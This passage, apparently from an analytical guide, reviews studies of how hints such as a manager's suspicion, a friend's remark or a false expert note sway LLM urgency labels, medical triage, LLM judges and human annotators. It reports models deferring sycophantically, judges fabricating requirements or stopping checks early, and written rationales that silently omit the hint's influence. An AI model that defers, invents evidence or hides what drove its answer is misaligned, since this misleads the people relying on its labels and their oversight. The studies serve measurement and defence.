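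Replacing "right?" with the more tentative "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points on average. Parikh tried "I'm leaning toward Luna" on 17 models that resisted "right?", and 15 of them agreed at least as often as with the neutral question. "I suspect this is urgent" is also a tentative statement of belief, so it looks more like the wordings that newer models still follow. "Can you confirm?" may be closer to "right?", although Parikh did not test it.

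These percentages can't serve as error rates for urgency labels, because neither cat name is wrong. If a person has settled on Luna, that is a fairly good reason to think Luna is the better name for their cat, but a manager's suspicion doesn't make a ticket urgent. The effect of "right?" also depended heavily on the neutral question Parikh compared it with. It was −17 points against "Should I go with Luna?" and about −1 point against a question that gave both names.

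*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that sycophancy rises as users move from asking a question to making a statement to expressing conviction. That agrees with Parikh's result for stated preferences, but not with the newer models' resistance to "right?", which sounds surer than a plain question. Parikh thinks these models are reacting to the form of the request, since they accept the same preference when the user states it another way.

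### A friend's opinion in a health question

The most direct evidence on urgency itself comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The physicians rated the resulting 60 cases. The service had to choose among monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

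Each vignette appeared under 16 conditions, combining the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, an obstacle to getting care (present or absent) and someone else's opinion (present or absent). The researchers collected one response for each vignette under each condition, 960 in all. The opinion was a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" or, in some cases, a false alarm.

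In the borderline vignettes, where the physicians accepted two levels, the remark raised the share of responses in which the service departed from its baseline recommendation from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The patient's race and sex and the obstacles to care had no significant effect, though the data were too sparse to rule out meaningful differences. Because the researchers ran each condition only once, some of the 32 shifts may be random, but random shifts were probably uncommon, since only 8 occurred without the remark.

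The published odds ratio for the remark is 11.7, much larger than the raw counts suggest. Odds are the number of responses that shifted divided by the number that did not, so the counts give

(32 / 208) / (8 / 232) ≈ 4.5

The odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a regression that gives each vignette its own baseline tendency to shift and estimates the effect of the remark within a vignette. Pooling the vignettes is also correct, but it gives a smaller odds ratio when they differ a lot in how easily they shift, even though the remark's effect within each vignette is unchanged. Suppose a remark raises the chance of a shift from 10% to 50% in half the vignettes and from 50% to 90% in the other half. The odds ratio is 9 in each half, but across all the vignettes the chance rises from 30% to 70%, which gives an odds ratio of only about 5.4.

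The odds of a shift rose 11.7-fold for a given vignette and 4.5-fold across the whole set. Shifts rose fourfold as a share of responses, by 10 percentage points, so they did not become 11.7 times as common. The 11.7 estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 40 shifts, and its 95% interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6.

The recommendation became less stable with the remark, but it is hard to say how many of the shifts were mistakes, because 30 of the 32 that occurred with the remark stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. The published totals also don't show how often the service followed the friend's opinion. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more, but these totals combine remarks that minimised symptoms with remarks that raised false alarms. The paper's abstract mentions only the first kind, while its methods section includes both.

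The remark had no significant effect in the clear cases, where the physicians had settled on one level. In the article's *Peer Review File*, Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that strong clinical evidence leaves little room for an outside opinion to influence the answer. This is plausible and fits the finding that models follow anchors more readily when they are unsure. But the researchers measured any change of recommendation in borderline cases and only undertriage in clear ones. If reassurance increased undertriage and false alarms reduced it, the two effects could partly cancel out in the clear cases.

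The friend's remark also differs from the manager's suspicion in being part of the patient's own message, so guidelines may allow labellers to count it as evidence. A model might treat the two differently, but the test can't show whether it does.

### Criticism of the vignettes

Most of the public argument has been about a different result from the same test. ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies. Those 64 responses came from four vignettes about asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service never underestimated the urgency in 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection.

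One of the journal's reviewers objected that real patients don't write like the vignettes and that a forced choice of four letters prevents the service from hedging. The reviewer added that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if most of the variations leave the answer unchanged. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed uniform wording to isolate each cue's effect, and acknowledged that they had not tried other prompts.

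In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes, without the friend's remark, to six frontier models in several formats. On the four emergency vignettes, the undertriage rate was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when they rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the rewritten cases but required a single letter. Every free-text answer counted as undertriage fell into the 24-to-48-hour category, although the models typically advised the patient to be seen the same day and often named signs that should send them to the emergency department at once. A physician who checked the results also disagreed that the asthma cases clearly belonged in the emergency department.

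This replication left out the friend's remark, so it can't show whether the remark shifts borderline cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran all 16 versions of the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers varied especially when the remark was present. The remark may therefore influence other models even in cases the original physicians considered clear. The asthma case is weak evidence for this, since the physician who reviewed it thought a less urgent answer was defensible.

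A prompt can also change an urgency label without containing anyone's opinion. In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026) told ChatGPT that it was answering a patient, a general physician or an orthopaedic surgeon. Of 24 cases that needed urgent assessment, it undertriaged 10 when addressing the patient, 6 for the general physician and 3 for the surgeon. The patient prompt also asked for simple language, and each case ran only once per prompt, so the cause and size of the difference are uncertain. Still, a support desk that compares labels from two teams should check that both teams' prompts describe the reader the same way.

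### Separating belief from caution

Yamin and colleagues reused the ChatGPT Health vignettes to test whether the missed emergencies came from poor medical judgement or from too high a threshold for sending people to hospital. They asked six models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in separate conversations, what the patient should do. They then used the answers to estimate how likely an emergency had to be before each model recommended hospital, and so the relative weight it implicitly gave to misses and false alarms.

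The four models they examined most closely ranked the cases well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, each would assign the higher probability to the emergency 95% to 99% of the time. Yet ChatGPT Health, which reportedly ran on one of these models, GPT-5-mini, had caught only 48% of emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% without more false alarms.

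Excessive reluctance therefore explains much of the undertriage, but probably not all of it. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict, even allowing for its low rate of false alarms. The researchers could not test the service directly because the January version was no longer available and OpenAI had not disclosed its settings. GPT-5.4 closely followed a stated cost ratio, Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini barely responded at its lowest reasoning setting.

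The same method could show how a manager's suspicion affects a model's label. If the suspicion raises the stated probability that the export ticket is urgent, it has changed the model's belief about the ticket. If only the label changes, the suspicion has made the model more cautious. Yamin and colleagues' analysis pools the vignettes with and without the friend's remark, so it doesn't separate the two effects for that hint.

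For a manager who mainly worries about missing urgent tickets, "Missing an urgent ticket is ten times as bad as a false alarm" is also a better instruction than "I suspect this is urgent", because it applies equally to every ticket. If labellers respond to a suspicion about one ticket by becoming more cautious, they can end up giving an identical ticket a different label.

### Patients who favour a diagnosis

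Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested a much more insistent hint. They turned 1,273 questions from a medical licensing exam into conversations between a model and a simulated patient. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers and kept returning to the symptoms that fitted it. After three rounds, the model chose from the exam's four options.

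Accuracy fell in all six models. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 73% to 66%, GPT-4o from 82% to 74%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The patient's preferred answer accounted for 47% to 81% of the errors. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That comparison probably exaggerates the patient's influence, because the researchers chose the most plausible wrong answer, which models would tend to pick anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence because it compares the same questions with and without the bias.

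Warning the models in the prompt to look out for patient bias changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points. Passing the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, raised accuracy on the biased conversations for five of the six original models. But o1-mini also diagnosed more accurately when the patient was unbiased, so these gains overstate how well it corrected for the bias. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the researchers calculate that o1-mini recovered 139% of the lost accuracy, but the gap between biased and unbiased conversations only narrowed from 7.0 to 5.5 points. For GPT-4o, the gap widened from 8.5 to 12.4 points.

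This probably happened because the patient's emphasis was still in the transcript. When o1-mini conducted the whole consultation, it lost only 2 points to the bias. In a support queue, the hint could similarly bias a second model that reads the manager's message along with the first model's reply.

The experiment tested diagnosis and other exam questions rather than urgency, and its models are old. Its two versions also differed in more than the simulated patient's opinion, because the patient gave less prominence to the facts that contradicted it. A manager who forwards the customer's message unchanged and adds a sentence stating a suspicion would probably have less influence than that patient.

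### How much the opening complaint matters

The customer's first sentence is legitimate evidence, but a labeller can still give it too much weight. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed six models nurse–patient conversations in stages and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5 at each stage. The first four turns contained the chief complaint (the main reason for the visit), and later turns added history and vital signs. The study used 425 simulated conversations and 50 written by clinicians.

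The models' agreement with the correct urgency levels was no better at the end of the conversation than just after the complaint. Removing later turns hardly changed agreement, whereas removing the complaint did. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, agreement returned to its original value once the models reached the complaint. The models therefore seem to rely more on what the complaint contains than on its coming first.

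On 50 of the simulated conversations, the researchers let the models and three clinicians decide when they had heard enough. The clinicians usually waited longer. They scored at least 0.89 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large errors count more than small ones, while the best model scored 0.30. The later turns evidently contained information that people could use. The models could pick out warning signs from those turns, but in the four models where the researchers could measure it, the probability of the correct urgency level fell as the conversation went on.

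The models' answers were also concentrated at levels 2 and 3, much as ChatGPT Health did worst on its least and most urgent cases. On an ordered scale, a tendency towards the middle can look like sycophancy. If a manager suspects that a minor ticket is moderately urgent and the model agrees, the model may have given its usual answer. Comparing that answer with the one from the neutral prompt, or asking about the same ticket with the opposite suspicion, would show whether it had.

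None of these experiments varies only a requester's suspicion of urgency while leaving an ordinary message unchanged. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes a related gap in sycophancy research, which has mostly used subjective questions rather than ones with a verifiable answer. An experiment that varied only the suspicion would be inexpensive to run on support tickets with labels that careful human readers had agreed on. It would need many borderline tickets, since a friend's remark had its clearest effect on ChatGPT Health in borderline cases. It would also need an agreed way to decide which label the guidelines support for those tickets.

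## Why reasoning and checking the evidence do not remove the effect

A support model with access to the product could open the old export page and see that it works. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a check settles the label, whatever the manager suspects, using models that grade other models' work.

The work came from five sets of tasks: changing databases, reorganising files, answering research questions from the web, completing jobs in a command-line terminal and fixing software bugs. Each grader, or judge, received a full log of what the other model had done and tools for inspecting the result, and had to investigate before deciding whether the task had succeeded. Separate automatic checks supplied the correct verdict.

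Each judge graded about 980 tasks three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then graded every task three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident that it left some requirements unmet (or, if the judge had failed the work, that it met them all). The note contained no evidence, and it was true only when the majority verdict was wrong.

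| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |

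The paper's headline claim is that a false note overturns up to 40% of correct verdicts. The 40% is the average for Opus 4.7, with each task set weighted equally. For individual pairs of judge and task set, the harmful flip rate ranged from 3% to 77%, though the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts, 36 of which flipped.

All four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones, so they weren't simply following the note. But about three quarters of their verdicts were correct without the note, and three of the four judges lost more correct verdicts than they gained. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Sonnet 4.6 gained as many correct verdicts as it lost, but it may have had an advantage because it had done the work itself in the terminal and bug-fixing tasks. It gave up 5% of its correct verdicts on those tasks, compared with 21%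 on the other three sets.

A much weaker remark, from somebody who had only skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete, still had some effect. The judges gave up 11% of their correct verdicts, averaged over judges and task sets, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Some of the 11% is probably noise, since even a majority of three runs can change by chance. The weaker remark is the closest match in the study to "I suspect this is urgent".

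The two Claude judges gave in more often in runs where they took more steps (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the other two judges gave in less often when they took more steps. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that telling the Claude models to investigate more won't fix the problem. The evidence for that is weak, because the judges chose how many steps to take. Difficult tasks take more steps, and judges are probably easier to sway on them. A judge whose findings contradict the expert may also check again before giving in.

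### Which notes have the most influence

To compare wordings, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 work that had failed and a list of seven or nine kinds of fault. The model marked each kind as present or absent, with and without a note about the faults on the list. The percentages below give the increase in faults marked present as a share of those the model had not marked present without the note. A score of 100% would mean that the model marked every fault on the list as present when given the note.

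| Property of the note | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or check | States that the faults are present: 65% | Flags the faults for the judge to verify: 22% |
| Confidence | "Definitely": 62% | "Possibly": 22% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert: 80% | An earlier language-model judge: 38% |
| Position | In the system prompt (the standing instructions): 77% | In one of the agent's own messages: 43% |

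A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as an irrelevant note of the same length, so the claim matters more than the mention of a reviewer. Removing the reviewer's name wouldn't help much, because an unattributed claim had a larger effect (62%) than one attributed to an automated checker (54%).

These results come from a single model. The list of faults had no answer key, so some of the faults the judge added may have been real, especially when the note included a request to verify them. Brown and colleagues also did not test notes that arrive as the output of a software tool, where a jury's verdict was so persuasive in *Not Just RLHF*.

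On four of the five task sets, a note that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a note that it had succeeded, for example 53% against 14% on web research. It may be easier to find something wrong with good work than to explain away a visible failure. The pattern reversed on the bug-fixing tasks (21% against 36%), perhaps because the logs often contained passing tests, which are hard to dispute. The study did not include urgency labels, but a hint that a text is urgent also implies that something is wrong, so it might be harder to resist than a hint that the text is not urgent.

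### Over-trust, fabrication and stopping early

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types by comparing each run with the same judge's run without the note.

In over-trust, the judge investigates about as well as it does without the note, reaches the correct conclusion, and then reverses it to match the note. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a new database, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and still failed the work in deference to the expert. A judge can also do this less openly, by reinterpreting a detail. In a web research task, the answer called a museum's instrument a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, a member of the huqin family. The judge found this discrepancy with and without the note, but treated it as a minor inaccuracy until the note was added, when it failed the whole answer over it.

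Fabrication, which the paper calls hallucination, means that the judge invents evidence or a requirement. One judge confirmed that a text-editing script met every stated condition, then marked it down because two of its three macros weren't "meaningful", though the task had never required them to be.

A judge given a note can stop checking at the first evidence that the note is right. In one task, a model was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but analysed 12 invented ones instead. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and caught this. With a note that the work was complete, it looked only at the 12-row tables and scored the work 95 out of 100 for completeness.

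On the export ticket, an over-trusting labeller would note that the old page still works and answer "urgent" anyway. A fabricating labeller might claim that the customer can't run payroll. A labeller that stopped early would read about the grey button and miss the rest of the sentence.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful flips for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus. The two smaller models' failures were spread more evenly across the three types. Brown and colleagues name Opus 4.7 in their methods and settings but Opus 4.6 in two passages about failure types, so it is unclear which version the 75% describes.

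A panel of three language models sorted the flips by cause, and it overcounted fabrication. On 97 flips that three people also sorted, the panel attributed 27% to fabrication, while the people attributed 9%. The people attributed 73% to over-trust and 18% to stopping early, which supports the main finding. If most failures are over-trust, better tools won't prevent them, because the judge already has the evidence it needs.

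### Guarding against the note, or learning to use it

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The simplest was one line that warned the judge any earlier review might be unreliable and told it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The second was a checklist that made the judge list the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each. The third was a page of advice distilled from the judge's past runs. The last was a second pass, without tools, that reversed a "fail" if the judge had cited no specific failure.

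| Remedy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Net change in correct verdicts per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −60 |
| One-line guard | 5% | 12% | −8 |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | −73 |
| Page of advice | 8% | 13% | −28 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | −48 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the judge would get 750 of the 1,000 tasks right without a note, which is close to Sonnet 4.6's actual accuracy.

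Brown and colleagues stress that the remedies that prevented the most harm also removed the most benefit. The guard lowered the harmful flip rate by 13 percentage points and the helpful flip rate by 18. But a judge that is usually right starts with far more correct verdicts than wrong ones, so the guard still removed most of the net loss. It also prevented a larger proportion of the harmful flips (72%) than of the helpful ones (60%). The guard might do less well against other hints, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note to expect.

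Brown and colleagues nevertheless argue against hiding such notes from judges. In about a third of the helpful flips, the judge made a check it had skipped without the note. In one task, a model claimed a film was on a director's published list, but the website blocked the judge from viewing it. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With the note, it found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film wasn't there and failed the work. In another 38% of helpful flips, the judge reread evidence it already had, and in the remaining 29% it deferred to a note that happened to be right. Brown and colleagues want a judge that credits a note only when its own investigation confirms it, but none of their remedies produced one.

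Until one does, the value of showing a note depends on how often the note is right when it disagrees with the judge. If that share is q, showing the note adds correct verdicts on average when

q × helpful flip rate > (1 − q) × harmful flip rate

With rates of 30% and 18%, the notes must be right in 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.30), or 37.5%, of disagreements for the judge to break even on accuracy. With the guard, the break-even point is about 29%. The notes in the experiment were right only about a quarter of the time because they contradicted every verdict. A careful expert might be right in most disagreements, in which case even a judge that defers too much would become more accurate. A manager who has only skimmed the ticket may not be right often enough to reach the break-even point.

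This argument is stronger for a decision about what to do than for a label that should record what the evidence supports. The main benefit for such a label is the new checks, and a request to verify a particular point might prompt those checks without suggesting a verdict. Brown and colleagues did not measure how often such requests lead to corrections.

### Whether the written reasoning reveals the hint

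The judge in the database case wrote that it was deferring to the expert, so readers could see why the verdict had changed, but models' explanations often omit such influences. This kind of hint test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards particular answers and found that the models' step-by-step explanations justified those answers without mentioning the source of the bias.

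In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. The models judged 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and each text came with a sentence claiming who had written it or when. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the researchers swapped the dates. Swapping "expert" and "unknown source" changed the share from 62% to 44%. Gemini's largest shift was 22 percentage points, on stories attributed to a human or a language model. Some other shifts were three to seven points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

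None of the models' reasons mentioned the labels; they cited clarity, fluency and completeness. The prompt partly encouraged this by asking for a brief explanation of why the chosen text was better, and the models might have reported the label's influence if asked. Still, labelling systems usually store brief reasons like these.

Longer reasoning does help many models resist a hint, as Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*. They gave six models about 3,100 factual questions and a similar number of questions without a correct answer, such as moral dilemmas. The hint was either the user's opinion or a suggestion from a Stanford professor. The table shows how many originally correct answers changed to the hinted one, without and with step-by-step reasoning.

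| Model | User's opinion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% → 8% | 84% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% → 25% | 51% → 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% → 24% | 77% → 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% → 14% | 50% → 23% |
| o3-mini | 5% → 1% | 22% → 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% → 17% | 16% → 25% |

These models are old, and reasoning made one of them worse. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiments, reasoning also did not reliably stop earlier labels from influencing GPT-4.1. Across all six models and both hints, 2,533 answers to factual questions that had followed the hint no longer did so when the model reasoned, but 791 followed it only when the model reasoned. With reasoning, several models also switched more often to an option that was neither their original answer nor the hinted one. Llama did this in 4% of its answers without reasoning and in more than 30% with it. Feng and colleagues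 regard these switches as independent thinking, but if the original answer was correct, a labelling team still loses a correct label.

Feng and colleagues then examined the reasoning that the three small open models gave for answers that still followed the hint. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and the last line switched to the hinted one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or stated a false fact that led to the hinted answer. On questions without a correct answer, it usually gave only the arguments for the hinted side. The reasoning hardly differed in sentence length, vocabulary or tone from what the same models wrote without a hint, so these features wouldn't help a reviewer identify the affected answers.

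The written reasoning usually did not mention the hint, even when reasoning had corrected the answer. Leaving out the hint therefore does not show whether the model resisted it or followed it.

### When reasoning supplies arguments for the hinted label

Asking a judge to assess each criterion separately might keep it focused on the text. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 pairs of summaries. A language model had written both summaries in each pair. Two people checked 100 pairs, and each called more than 90 of them ties. The researchers then displayed labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction program.

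With a plain prompt and no labels, the judges chose the first summary 46% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. When a label attributed it to a language model, they chose it 75% to 100% of the time. Another prompt included an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. With this prompt and no labels, the judges recognised 71% to 84% of the pairs as ties. With labels, they recognised only 8% to 22% as ties and chose the summary attributed to the language model 66% to 92% of the time.

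The paper concludes that reasoning by criteria increased the label's influence, since the share choosing the favoured summary rose by 55 to 71 points, compared with 29 to 49 under the plain prompt. That comparison is partly unfair because the judges never declared a tie under the plain prompt, so the share started near half and had less room to rise. The final shares were similar under the two prompts, which is still disappointing for a procedure that had worked well without labels. The four criteria may have given the judges more ways to justify a preference that came from the label.

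The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. The paper reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These figures are hard to take literally because, by the paper's own formula, even unrelated texts would score about 0.5. On a second measure, the wording leaned towards the displayed label in about 43% of explanations from Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% from Llama-3.1-8B and at most 10% from the other models. The paper's tables also give conflicting results for swapped labels, which weakens its finding that false labels hardly affect judges under a plain prompt.

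The researchers also tried a stricter procedure, in which the judge writes notes with quotations and can't revise them before scoring. The judge then returned ties for more than 80% of pairs, whatever the labels. Ties are correct for these summaries, but a judge that always answered "tie" would have done just as well.

Written reasoning still affects the answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) studied how five newer models that reason about images respond when a user insists on a wrong answer. If either the reasoning or the answer shifted towards the user's claim, the other nearly always did too. In cases where a model had given in, the researchers replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, leaving the user's claim in the prompt. This restored the correct answer in 79% of cases involving maths problems but only 31%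 of those involving pathology images.

A worked maths solution normally ends with its answer, so the model may have recovered some of those answers by copying. The pathology questions were yes-or-no questions about what an image showed, which is closer to an urgency label than a long derivation is. The lower figure suggests that giving a labeller sound reasoning often won't be enough while the hint is still in the prompt.

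### What a rationale can prove

A written rationale can show that a label is defensible if a reader checks it against the text. On the export ticket, the reader can confirm that a quoted sentence is in the message and that the guidelines contain the rule the model cites. These checks catch fabricated facts, invented requirements, and the contradictions that Feng and colleagues often found, such as a rationale that mentions the working old page but still ends with "urgent".

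Selective reasoning is harder to catch because every sentence in it can be true. A reader who saw only one of the two explanations about the huqin could find either reasonable. When a judge stops early, the rationale omits a check, and the reader has to return to the original evidence to notice.

Rationales are much weaker evidence about whether a hint influenced the label. If a model writes that it is deferring to the manager, that is a good reason to discard the label and ask again. But a rationale that doesn't mention the hint is a poor reason to trust the label, because the omission may not be evidence either way. It wasn't in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, where the reasons would have omitted the hint whether or not it had determined the verdict.

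Islam and colleagues' graders could see where a model's reasoning had changed under pressure because they could compare it with the reasoning the model wrote without pressure. Suppose the model, after reading the manager's suspicion, labels the ticket urgent because "the customer cannot use the export button", which is true and relevant. If the same model reliably answers the neutral prompt with "the old export page still works, so this is not urgent", then the suspicion determined which of the two facts it treated as decisive.

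## How suggested labels influence human labellers

Many teams ask a person to approve a model's labels before using them. If the manager's suspicion has led the model to call the export ticket urgent, this reviewer is the last person who can catch the mistake. But the reviewer usually sees the model's label next to the ticket, and that label is also a hint.

In pre-annotation, a model labels every item before a human labeller sees it. The labelling tool shows each item with the model's label, either as text or as an option already selected on the form. The labeller confirms or corrects the label, and the team treats the result as a human label.

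*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Tilman Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes how a suggested label changes the labeller's decision. The labeller first considers whether the suggested label is correct, and considers the others only if it isn't. The labeller is then judging whether the suggested label is acceptable rather than which label fits best. Both questions lead to the same label on a clear ticket, but on a borderline one a careful labeller might find both "today" and "this week" acceptable, and would then confirm whichever one the model had suggested.

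### Faster, more confident, or just more like the model

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much suggested labels influence people's choices. Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt mentioned, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt under each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

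The first of four groups saw no suggestions, the second saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4, and the third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. For the fourth group, GPT-4's choices were already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B and with conversations from Boston. In all, 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations (the published abstract gives 350 people).

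GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. The assisted groups may have spent some of the extra time on an additional question, which asked how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers. But they did no better on the test questions mixed into the task, whose answers nearly everyone had agreed on in an earlier trial.

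The crowd's majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when the form made no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when it suggested those themes, depending on how it presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI therefore did little to stop them from following the suggestions. All five people chose the same theme as GPT-4 in 8% of cases without suggestions and in 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's choices.

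A shift this large can change a study's conclusions. The unassisted crowd found only four excerpts in which someone had based a health decision on data, making this the rarest of three personal motivations. The crowd that saw GPT-4's list found 19, which tied this motivation for second place. A support manager who counts urgent tickets after people have reviewed a model's suggestions could be misled in the same way.

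### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Teams often test a model by comparing its labels with labels that people have approved. If those people saw the model's labels first, the test is circular, because the model's labels influenced the approved ones.

Schroeder and colleagues scored both models with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds (1 is perfect). GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of the unassisted crowd and 0.79 against those of the crowd that had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. On one theme, trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the two crowds' labels differed.

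How much a circular test flatters a model depends on what reviewers do with its suggestions. Say a share *a* of the suggestions is correct. Reviewers accept a share *w* of the wrong suggestions and change a share *r* of the correct ones. The model's apparent accuracy is then the share of its suggestions that survive review:

apparent accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 tickets correctly, and a reviewer leaves the correct labels alone, fixes 15 of the 30 mistakes and accepts the other 15. If the reviewed labels become the answer key, the model appears to be 85% accurate. A perfect model would also score 85%, because it would disagree with the key on the 15 tickets where the reviewer accepted a mistake.

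Crowdworkers' agreement on the themes was only low to medium in a preliminary test, so GPT-4 may have been right in some of the cases where the unassisted majority disagreed with it. Schroeder and colleagues did not try to establish which set of labels was better. But their result does show that the 0.79 is not evidence of GPT-4's accuracy, since people would probably have followed many of its suggestions whether they were right or wrong.

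One model's suggestions can also improve the apparent accuracy of another. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* with parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence. A parser labels each word with its part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two (in "the customer opened the page", "page" is the object of "opened"). The labellers were five linguistics students at MIT with two months of training and five months of experience with such analyses.

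The students worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. None of the students knew whether the analysis they were correcting came from a person or a program. The researchers scored both parsers against each of the three resulting answer keys. The scores below are the percentage of words for which a parser gave both the right dependency and the right relation.

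| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's analysis, corrected by another student | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's analysis, corrected by a student | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's analysis, corrected by a student | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the students' own analyses, but each beat the other by three to five points on the answer key built from its own output. Each also scored two to three points higher on the key built from the other's output than on the students' own analyses. Both parsers tend to make certain choices that people don't, and the students had left some of these uncorrected. So a team that compares two models on labels suggested by a third can't assume the scores are unbiased just because neither model supplied the suggestions.

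The fifth student then judged the places where the keys differed, without knowing where each analysis came from. The judges preferred the students' key to Turbo's in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the type of label, and to RBG's in 57% to 61%. Most of the difference came from analyses that only one parser had produced. When both parsers had produced the same analysis and a student had approved it, the judges preferred the alternative from the students' key only 52% to 58% of the time.

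This comparison somewhat favours the students' key, because two people worked on each of its sentences and only one worked on each sentence in the parsers' keys. A 1993 study for the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically analysed text, found that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels gave better results than labelling from scratch, but it had no second round of review for the labels written from scratch. The extra review of the students' key doesn't explain why each parser did best on its own key, though, since both parsers' keys received the same amount of human work.

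### Who accepts wrong suggestions

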